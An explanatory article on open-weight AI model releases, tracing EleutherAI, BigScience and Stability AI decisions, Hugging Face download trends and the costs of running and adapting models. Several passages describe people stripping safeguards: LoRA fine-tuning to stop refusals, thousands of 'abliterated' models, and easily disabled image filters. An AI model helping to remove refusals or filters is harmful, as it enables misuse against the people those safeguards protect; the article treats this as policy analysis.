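# Open-weight AI releases and who decides on their risks

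## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, change how it behaves and pass it on. Volunteer groups, universities and companies have published models this way since at least 2019, and many of them call it democratising AI. The organisation that built a model usually makes the release decision, which is the choice of whether, when, to whom and on what terms to make the model available. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no standards body that could settle what a responsible release is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model.

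### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers and combines them with numbers stored in the model, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token). OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Weights do nothing by themselves. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts three parts in a model: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the learned parameters (the weights), and the code that runs them. But the weights cost the most to produce and determine the model's behaviour, so debates about release are mostly about them.

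Developers set a model's weights by training it. They start with more or less random numbers, have the model predict tokens in an enormous body of text, and after each batch shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a family of Swiss models built by the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The team trained the first Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, it trained the smaller model on roughly 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, now including images and audio.

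A model at this stage continues text well but answers questions unreliably and has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous ones. The developer then trains it to answer reliably and to refuse dangerous questions, using example answers, rewards for answers that a program can check, and pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The refusals it learns are safeguards stored in the weights. Other safeguards, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them.

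Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged, trains a small set of added numbers, and can adapt a general model to a special task in hours on one high-end graphics chip. A hospital can use LoRA to teach a model the hospital's terminology, and someone else can use it to train a model to stop refusing requests.

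### A service and a copy

Most people use AI through a service. They type into ChatGPT or Claude, the request travels to the company's computers, and an answer comes back, but the weights stay with the company. A model that outsiders can use only in this way is called closed. The company has a good deal of control over how people use a closed model, since it can log requests, limit their number, block an account, or change the model overnight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could find and ban them partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees.

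A developer's control over a hosted model can also inconvenience ordinary users. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, AI Central noted, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't depend on the developer in this way, and its data stay on those machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described an open-weight model to CBS News as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

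Running an open-weight model on your own hardware can be expensive, though. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised graphics chips, which cost about $25,000 each, not including servers. A user without that money can rent machines from a cloud company or send requests to a firm that hosts the model. NVIDIA (2026), for example, hosts Kimi K3 on its own site and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. The user then depends on a company to run the model, but a different company from the one that trained it.

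The hardware needed to run a model's weights also changes over time. Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires more. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold training data that they cannot lawfully share,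 but they must describe it in full.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone copy, fine-tune and sell it, with two conditions aimed at large businesses. A company that offers the model to others as a service must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million a year. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot published code as well as weights, but it withheld the training datasets and explained only how it collected them. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* pointed out. CBS News nevertheless counts Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, which shows how loosely the terms are used.

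Apertus 1.5 is open-source in the fuller sense. Its team published the weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the training and evaluation code, and every dataset used, along with a charter of the principles meant to guide the model's behaviour.

Some developers benefit from the confusion between open weights and open source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term "open-washing" for firms that claim the reputation or legal advantages of open source without publishing the materials that would justify the claim. Releases of weights alone are common. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model entries, classified 27 as open weights and 14 as open source, though it chose the entries for comparison and did not take a census.

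Whether a developer releases training data and code along with the weights matters less for risk than the dispute over terminology suggests. Data and code let outsiders check how the developer made the model and repeat the work. But the weights alone are enough to run the model, repurpose it or strip its safeguards, which is why Özcan and colleagues treat access to weights as the pressing issue for governance.

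### The range between closed and open

Several arrangements fall between a secret model and a free download. In 2023, Solaiman, who works at the hosting platform Hugging Face, arranged them in a gradient of six levels, based on releases from the preceding five years. Each successive level gives users more to work with and leaves the developer less control.

| Level | What a user can do | What control the developer keeps |
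|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most read an announcement or look at samples the developer picked | All of it |
| Gradual or staged release | Whatever the present stage allows | The timing, and the option of stopping before the next stage |
| Hosted access | Enter requests and read answers on a website or in an app | Filters, monitoring, accounts, the model itself |
| Access through an API (a connection for other software) | Build products on the model, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | The same, with limits on the rate of requests |
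| Downloadable | Run, examine, fine-tune and copy the model on any sufficient hardware | Licence terms, and whatever data or code it held back |
| Fully open | All of that, and study or repeat the training | Licence terms |

Developers lose the most control when they go from offering a model through an API to letting people download it. With an API, they can monitor what users do and cut off their access. Once the model has been downloaded, the licence is their only remaining control, and Özcan and colleagues judge that developers often have little means of enforcing one. Downloads also let researchers look inside a model, which they can examine only to a limited extent through an API.

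Staged release describes a path through the other levels over time, so it fits awkwardly among them. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between releases. Moonshot planned a much shorter interval for Kimi K3, opening a hosted version on 16 July 2026 and aiming to publish the weights by 27 July. While the weights were still unreleased, government testers in Britain and the United States used the hosted version to assess the model's skill at cyberattacks, as reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days would leave little time to act on a bad result. A leak can also cut the interval short, as when the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

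A developer can also gate a model, which means choosing who gets access. Solaiman treats this as a separate decision that can apply to a website or to a download. The gate works on a website because the developer can revoke an account, but a gate on downloads depends on every recipient keeping the file private. In February 2023, Meta granted researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, case by case. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), which gives gated and ungated downloads separate levels, reports that the weights were circulating online a week after Meta began taking requests. Solaiman calls such gates unreliable but grants that they are still some obstacle.

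The more modest gate on Apertus 1.5 records that the downloader accepts a use policy and gives the team a way to send updates. Even so, it does not fit the scale, on which a fully open system cannot have a gate.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to let regulators administer access, observes that Solaiman's levels, like the other well-known schemes for controlled access, describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface. These schemes set out the options in detail but leave the choice to the developer.

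### One release from start to finish

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the usual order of training, internal testing and then release. The company trained it in 2025 alongside a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Storyboard18's *OpenAI launches free customizable AI models for developers* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed the release several times, and that in July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. Before releasing its own models, the Apertus team checked by hand how they handled requests on topics including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, child sexual abuse, disinformation and harmful health advice. In both cases, the developers themselves decided when their models had passed.

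Next the developer chooses a licence. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification. Some developers prefer a behavioural-use licence, which allows people to copy and change a model but forbids the uses it lists. The developer also writes a model card, which describes the model and how to run it.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI uploaded both models to Hugging Face and GitHub. The Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-20b* has the typical contents of an upload: weight files, a licence, a model card and a usage policy. Together they take up 41.3 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

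People copied the weights and then made derivative models, by altering or combining published weights. The most common alteration is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision and 405 at half that. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, published a quantised version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, called *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*. By December 2025, the page for Unsloth's version showed 199,536 downloads in a month and listed 141 quantised versions of OpenAI's model. Other people had already built on Unsloth's version, and all of these models would remain if OpenAI deleted its page.

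Most adaptations, including quantisation, are not intended to cause harm, but some remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Models altered in this way are called "abliterated", and a CBS News search for that word on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 results.

### Who publishes, hosts and withholds

Volunteer collectives such as EleutherAI and BigScience build models in the open and usually publish everything. Companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States publish weights as part of a business. Hosting platforms, chiefly Hugging Face, store the files and let people find, download and republish them. Closed laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models and keep the weights of their best ones private.

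One organisation can belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI releases the weights of gpt-oss but keeps its strongest models closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open and announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, in the same week of October, as Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported.

Defenders of open release say that it spreads power that a few firms would otherwise hold. In an essay covered by Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration as the only safe path. Critics reply that being able to download a model gives people no say in whether it should have been released. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous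 to release, and that nobody can take it back once it is published.

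## How community groups decided to release their models

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It published a paper on how it had built the model, but kept the weights private and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through an API. Over the next two years a volunteer collective (EleutherAI), an international research collaboration (BigScience) and a British start-up (Stability AI) each put the weights of a large model online. Newer models have long since overtaken theirs, but defenders of open release still use the reasons these groups gave.

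### A chat server sets out to copy GPT-3

EleutherAI began among friends chatting online during the pandemic. Connor Leahy jokingly suggested that they compete with OpenAI, according to *Episode 3*, an Open Source Initiative podcast about the group. By EleutherAI's account, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 in the open. In *EleutherAI*, a description of the group by its members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

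Anyone can join the server, and there is no formal membership. Someone with an idea starts a project, recruits volunteers and asks for a share of the group's computing power, which comes from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Nearly all discussion takes place in channels that everyone on the server can read.

EleutherAI needed text to train its models, so it assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection, and published it at the end of 2020. In March 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights. GPT-J followed later that year with 6 billion, and InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reported that it was about as accurate as OpenAI's similarly sized version of GPT-3. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, offered a hosted version, and promised that the weights would follow in a week. The model had 20 billion weights, still only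 about a ninth as many as the full GPT-3.

Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI thinks seriously about its major releases, but they describe no vote, review board or outside body whose agreement it sought. The founders and the people running each project seem to have made the decisions. Critics could argue with them on the server, and the group acknowledged that people had raised reasonable safety concerns many times, but nothing obliged it to act on objections.

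### Why EleutherAI published

EleutherAI gave its reasons in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which InfoQ attributed to Leahy. The group argued that researchers need the weights of large models for important safety work, especially interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It said small models were no substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that scale were not catastrophically dangerous. It wanted researchers without much money to be able to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

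Researchers did use the models. Leahy later pointed to interpretability studies that used GPT-J. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Stella Biderman said that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models. An API would have been enough for some of these researchers. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concluded that APIs already served much of the research into how models behave, but not some kinds of interpretability work.

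The safety argument is therefore a good reason to give researchers the weights. It is a weaker reason to release them to everyone, because a developer can approve researchers case by case. Weights shared this way can still leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did.

EleutherAI also decided that it would not release a model with one quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3 and about 350 times the size of Kimi K3, so the limit has been too high to affect any real decision. Size is also a poor guide to ability. Cottier estimates that findings DeepMind published in March 2022 made it possible, given enough training text, to match GPT-3 with a model of about 15 billion weights, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size.

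The post claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that building such a model was simple in principle and mostly a matter of money. The post listed six other large models as evidence that well-funded groups were already acquiring the same abilities. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, so if those actors could get a model anyway, withholding the weights would only keep it from everyone else.

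EleutherAI did not think delay was a solution either. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had coped with faked images without banning Photoshop or stopping people from studying it. It said that companies that put a model behind a paid API gave up little and claimed credit for safety, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms remained a more serious threat. This argument depends on the claim that nobody can stop such models from spreading. Even if that is true, a temporary delay can give people time to study attacks and develop countermeasures, both of which EleutherAI called for in its post.

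### How much the GPT-3 paper gave away

Cottier's estimates allow a partial test of the claim that the paper had already done the damage. He estimated how much time OpenAI's published details saved the people who copied GPT-3, and how much more time code and data would have saved them.

| Information | Model affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
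| Training code, which OpenAI kept | GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code, which OpenAI kept | Meta's OPT-175B | Would have saved 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, which EleutherAI lacked | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI's volunteers worked on GPT-NeoX-20B for about fourteen months. Cottier's best guess is that ready-made code and data would have cut that to about eleven. Secrecy slowed a volunteer group by months and a large company by weeks, which supports EleutherAI's view that secrecy could not delay rich organisations for long.

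The same research gives less support to the 99% figure. The first openly available models of GPT-3's class arrived about two years after GPT-3, and Cottier judged that EleutherAI could not have replicated GPT-3 before February 2022. The blog post had argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could, but the volunteers had not yet built one when the post was published.

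Cottier's figures are informed guesses. For example, he based his estimate that published settings save about 8% of the computing cost of a copy on his own intuition and one expert's view. The figures also measure time rather than harm, and they leave out the most valuable thing in the paper, the news that a model this large was worth building, so they can't confirm or refute a percentage of damage.

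EleutherAI's assumption about who causes harm has a bigger problem. A government or a rich criminal group can train a model after reading a paper. Someone who wants to harass a neighbour or run a small fraud can't, but he can download one. If people like him do much of the harm, publishing the weights matters much more than publishing the paper.

Cottier also addressed the worry that EleutherAI's open copies speed up the race to build stronger models. He found that open weights had probably not sped it up significantly, because the leading companies had moved on by the time the copies appeared. He was 90% confident that publishing training code late would speed up those companies' future releases by no more than a month.

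### What Leahy said later

Leahy later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps its research private by default. He told an interviewer that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything. By his account, the group was the first to make at least two discoveries about what models could do, and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its intermediate steps. The group published that idea later.

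He also said releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, although he didn't think it was. He strongly disagreed with groups descended from EleutherAI that publish by default. In a later comment, he said that EleutherAI, at least while he led it, would not release models or discoveries that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

That rule is much stricter than a limit of one quadrillion weights, and it better explains the GPT-3 copies, since other organisations had already built larger models. But it means that members of a group that worked in public decided privately which discoveries were too risky to share. Phang and colleagues concede that the group could not check every public conversation for dangerous information and relied on its members to be careful.

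Leahy also worried about papers from closed laboratories. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind wanted to keep its March 2022 findings secret and met resistance from colleagues who wanted to publish. If the story is right, a few people inside one company decided to publish, and their decision helped everyone trying to match GPT-3 with less computing power.

### BigScience and BLOOM

Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a much larger collaboration funded by the French government, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues report in *Democratising AI* (2023). More than 1,000 volunteer developers from around the world split into working groups and spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

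In its 2022 announcement, BigScience said that universities, non-profits and smaller companies struggled to study or even use large language models because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to them. It was releasing BLOOM to change that. Meta gave a similar reason when it shared OPT-175B with researchers in May 2022. Keeping BLOOM private would have defeated BigScience's purpose, so the project mainly had to decide on what terms to release it.

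BigScience chose a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), a behavioural-use licence. Phang and colleagues note that it considered the potential harms of language models in making this choice. The licence let the project respond to those harms while still releasing the weights. BigScience was less open with its training data. Cottier found that BLOOM's data drew on other datasets but that the complete collection was not publicly available.

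Outsiders had little chance to follow BigScience's discussions. Phang and colleagues, who argue that EleutherAI was more open, point out that BigScience worked in an invite-only Slack workspace. A thousand people took part, which is a lot for a project of this kind, but they were AI developers who had volunteered to build a language model. Someone who doubted that the model should exist had little reason to join.

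### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the work on the company's image generator, with support from EleutherAI and from LAION, a German non-profit that provided the training images. Stability AI trained the model on its own cluster of 4,000 specialised chips. The licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach, Esser and contributors as the copyright holders, rather than the company.

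Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages in August 2022. Just over a thousand researchers received it first, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and its lack of filters against fake images of public figures had already caused controversy. By then more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Stability AI said it had learned a lot from their output, but it was already promising a public release "soon". The company had apparently already decided to publish the model, so the tests could affect only how it did so.

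The public release followed on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* credits Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams and CoreWeave's engineers with helping to prepare it. Together they added a behavioural-use licence and a classifier that removes unwanted images. The classifier was on by default, but users could easily adjust it.

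Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive and a former hedge fund manager, defended open release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the world's most powerful technology. He argued that people should build AI for themselves, because only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. In an interview with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, he said that "we" had to decide from society's point of view what should be open, and that private companies should probably not run the tools people use to create and learn.

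Yet Stability AI was an unelected private company, and it published Stable Diffusion before society had decided anything. Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque was defending open release as a way to spread control over AI, not commenting on who should decide whether to release a model or how. He was right that control spreads after a release, since anyone with a copy can adapt the model without the company's permission. But people who expected to be harmed by those copies had no say in whether to release the model.

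The company said that more than 200,000 people had downloaded the code by October. According to a New York Times report reproduced in *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I*, users who made their own version could easily disable the filter. The report also described widespread concern about violent images, nude images of people who had not consented, and propaganda. One person with a good graphics card can make such images, so EleutherAI's picture of a few highly dangerous actors fits this case badly.

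The release also undercut precautions that other developers had taken. Google researchers had published a paper on copying visual styles but withheld the code because people might use the technique to mislead viewers. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion within 11 days and then published the code. This supports EleutherAI's point that a paper can give away most of a secret, although the person also needed an open model to run the technique on.

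In November 2022 Stability AI itself became more cautious. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2 of Stable Diffusion made it harder to produce explicit images and pictures of celebrities. It also no longer imitated named artists on request. The company had removed explicit images from the training data and changed how the model interpreted requests. These restrictions did not affect copies of the old version.

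### The same people in different rooms

EleutherAI let anyone watch it work, BigScience admitted people by invitation, and Stability AI planned internally and with chosen partners. None of them gave outsiders the power to stop a release. They listened to people beyond their core teams, but mostly to those who wanted to build or use open models.

The three decisions were also not fully independent. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, advised Stability AI on the public release of Stable Diffusion and hosted the model's weights. Members of EleutherAI's community contributed to both BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI was one of EleutherAI's donors. Because the groups shared people, money and advisers, their decisions to publish are weaker evidence that publishing was wise than three independent decisions would be.

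OpenAI also made its own decision to keep GPT-3 behind an API, which left independent researchers dependent on whatever access the company offered. But OpenAI could have released the weights later, as it did in 2019 with the largest GPT-2 model after first withholding it, while the community groups could not withdraw weights they had already published.

### What became of the groups

Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and a series of departures by senior staff. He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI, and Verdict quoted his view that nobody can beat "centralised AI" with more centralised AI. Two executives took over as interim co-chief executives. The company had by then expanded from images into text and video.

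EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers. Because other organisations now publish large models, it has turned towards studying how models learn and building open datasets and tools. It also develops safeguards meant to survive the fine-tuning of open-weight models, which is harder than adding a filter that users can switch off.

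EleutherAI still holds that employees of a few for-profit companies should not be the only people making decisions about the future of AI. Its Discord server remains public but now caters to researchers, and the institute asks people who come to learn about AI research to mainly observe.

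## Whom open releases have brought in

Stable Diffusion drew in far more people than had built it. Thousands of volunteers made fine-tuned versions and small add-ons, many of which gave its pictures a particular artistic style. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which traces five years of downloads from Hugging Face, reports that models of Stable Diffusion's type rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year.

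Hugging Face grew quickly over the following years. It hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023 (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023) and 555,755 in March 2024 (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Hugging Face (2026) reported that it passed 2 million public models and reached 13 million users in 2025. But about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, so upload counts greatly overstate how much people use each other's work.

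### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the platform's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They also paid annotators to look more closely at 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Those models were less than 0.2% of everything on the site but made up 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's own summary attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently because it misread how the researchers drew this sample.)

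Among these popular models, companies' share of downloads fell by almost half.

| Who published the model | Share of downloads up to 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

Individuals' share of downloads can grow without many more individuals taking part. One account, Bingsu, received 5.3% of downloads over the whole period, close to Google's 6.5%. Nearly all of Bingsu's downloads were of two models, one of which, judging by its name, is a copy of someone else's.

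Many popular uploads are repackaged versions of other developers' models. Three groups that convert models into easier-to-run formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues therefore also did the analysis with each download credited to the original model's developer. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty still rose from about 20% to more than half, so repackaging does not explain the whole change. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model team) together accounted for 14% of the year's downloads.

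Among countries, China's models led that year with 17.1% of downloads, followed by those from the United States with 15.8%, Britain with 3.6% and India with 3.4%. Nearly 58% of downloads were of models from individuals and online groups that the researchers could not place in any country. No African or Latin American country was in the top ten, in that year or over the whole period. The people who download a model may live in a different country from the one it comes from.

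*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower group, about 1,500 language models from the main developers. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. These totals include every request for a model's files, even those from automated software, so the report's shares can't be compared with those of Longpre and colleagues. But both teams found that China overtook the United States.

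### Who builds on whose model

People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. One tree starts with a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and includes 146 derivatives over five generations, many of them from independent developers. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those were quantised copies, which are easier to run but have had no new training, and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

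Other families are much larger. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the name. Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

Lambert and Brand left out repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, which gives a better idea of how many people change a model in a way that others want. By their count, the share of new derivatives based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Many people now adapt models, but most of them start from Qwen, which is made by Alibaba. If Alibaba stops publishing, they can keep the weights they have but would need another source of newer ones.

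### What running, adapting and training cost

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, which explains much of this pattern. The table gives rough hardware costs for the smaller Apertus model (8 billion weights) and for Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion), one of the largest open-weight models of 2026. It uses the price Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues gave, about $25,000 per specialised graphics chip, and leaves out servers, electricity and staff.

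| Activity | Apertus, 8 billion weights | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | An ordinary laptop | Eight chips, about $200,000 |
| Adapting it with LoRA | One chip for some hours, about $25,000 to buy | At least the same eight chips, about $200,000 |
| Training it from scratch in three months | About 230 chips, $6 million | About 1,200 chips, $30 million |

The cost of running these models depends on how much memory they need. At half a byte per weight, a common setting for quantised models, Apertus needs 4 gigabytes and Muse Spark Open needs 408. Llama 3.1 405B needs about as much as Muse Spark Open when stored at one byte per weight, and that version runs on eight chips. Two high-end Apple desktops can also run Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3 would need more than three times as much memory.

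A computer that adapts a model with LoRA still has to hold all the original weights, so adapting a very large model takes at least as much hardware as running it. Someone who needs the hardware for only a few hours can rent it for far less than the price of buying it.

The training costs are estimated using a common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token of text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need 57 years to do this, so 230 chips would need three months. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights at a time, and its estimate in the table is based on the assumption that it also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The actual cost of either model would be higher, because developers also pay for failed experiments and data collection.

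Download records are consistent with these costs. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority with powerful hardware has moved to very large models while most people have not. Automated software also pulls the median down by downloading small models repeatedly. Even so, the typical downloaded model is about a twentieth the size of the smaller Apertus, and far smaller than the systems that dominate arguments about AI risk.

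Hardware is one obstacle to using open models, and the work of integrating and maintaining them is another. In 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its first *State of Open Source AI* report, which included a survey of developers by the research firm SlashData. The survey found that 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put one into a working product, against 63% for closed models. Carey (2026), who covered the full report in *Mozilla Report*, adds that the figure for open models was only slightly higher at large companies than at small ones (57% against 53%), while the gap for closed models was much wider (73% against 54%). Developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed the integration and maintenance work.

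### A third of the work and 4% of the revenue

Mozilla said that open models did roughly a third of real-world AI work but earned only 4% of the revenue. The two numbers seem to come from different periods of data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) explains that the one-third figure is open-weight models' share of tokens passing through OpenRouter. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, reported the same share in *State of AI*, using records of more than 100 trillion tokens that did not include the text itself. Open-weight models reached about a third of the total by late 2025, but their average over the whole year was closer to 27%.

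The 4% matches a study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who followed OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that closed models then had close to 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue. Open models therefore earned 4% of the revenue on about a fifth of the tokens. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's report as giving 20% and 4%. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. At those prices, a third of the tokens would have brought in about 6% of the revenue.

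OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It handles nearly 1% of world spending on language models through APIs, according to Nagle (2025) in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Its customers like to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open one, but it doesn't record any use of models that people run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter to measure use but decided against it because its customers and selection of models were too limited.

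Newer figures are higher. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a similar service that the cloud company runs for business software. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Their share of spending stayed below 4% until June and then jumped to 8.6%, almost entirely because of new models from Moonshot and Z.ai that cost far more per token than DeepSeek's. Vercel counted only four Chinese developers as open-weight, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

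A low share of revenue mostly benefits customers, who pay less, but it is a problem for whoever has to finance the next model. Other firms can host published weights and compete on price, so the developer may earn little from a model that many people use. Large companies such as Alibaba and Meta can pay for training from their other businesses, but a volunteer group has to find donors.

### Dependence on a few firms

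In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that open AI does little by itself to spread power. They accept that the most open systems let people inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. But building a comparable model from scratch, or serving one to millions of people, takes computing power, data and labour that only a few rich companies have. Companies that call their models open can therefore gain a reputation for sharing power while keeping the resources their position depends on. *Open, to What End?* (2026) notes that Widder and colleagues want the computing and the labour opened up as well.

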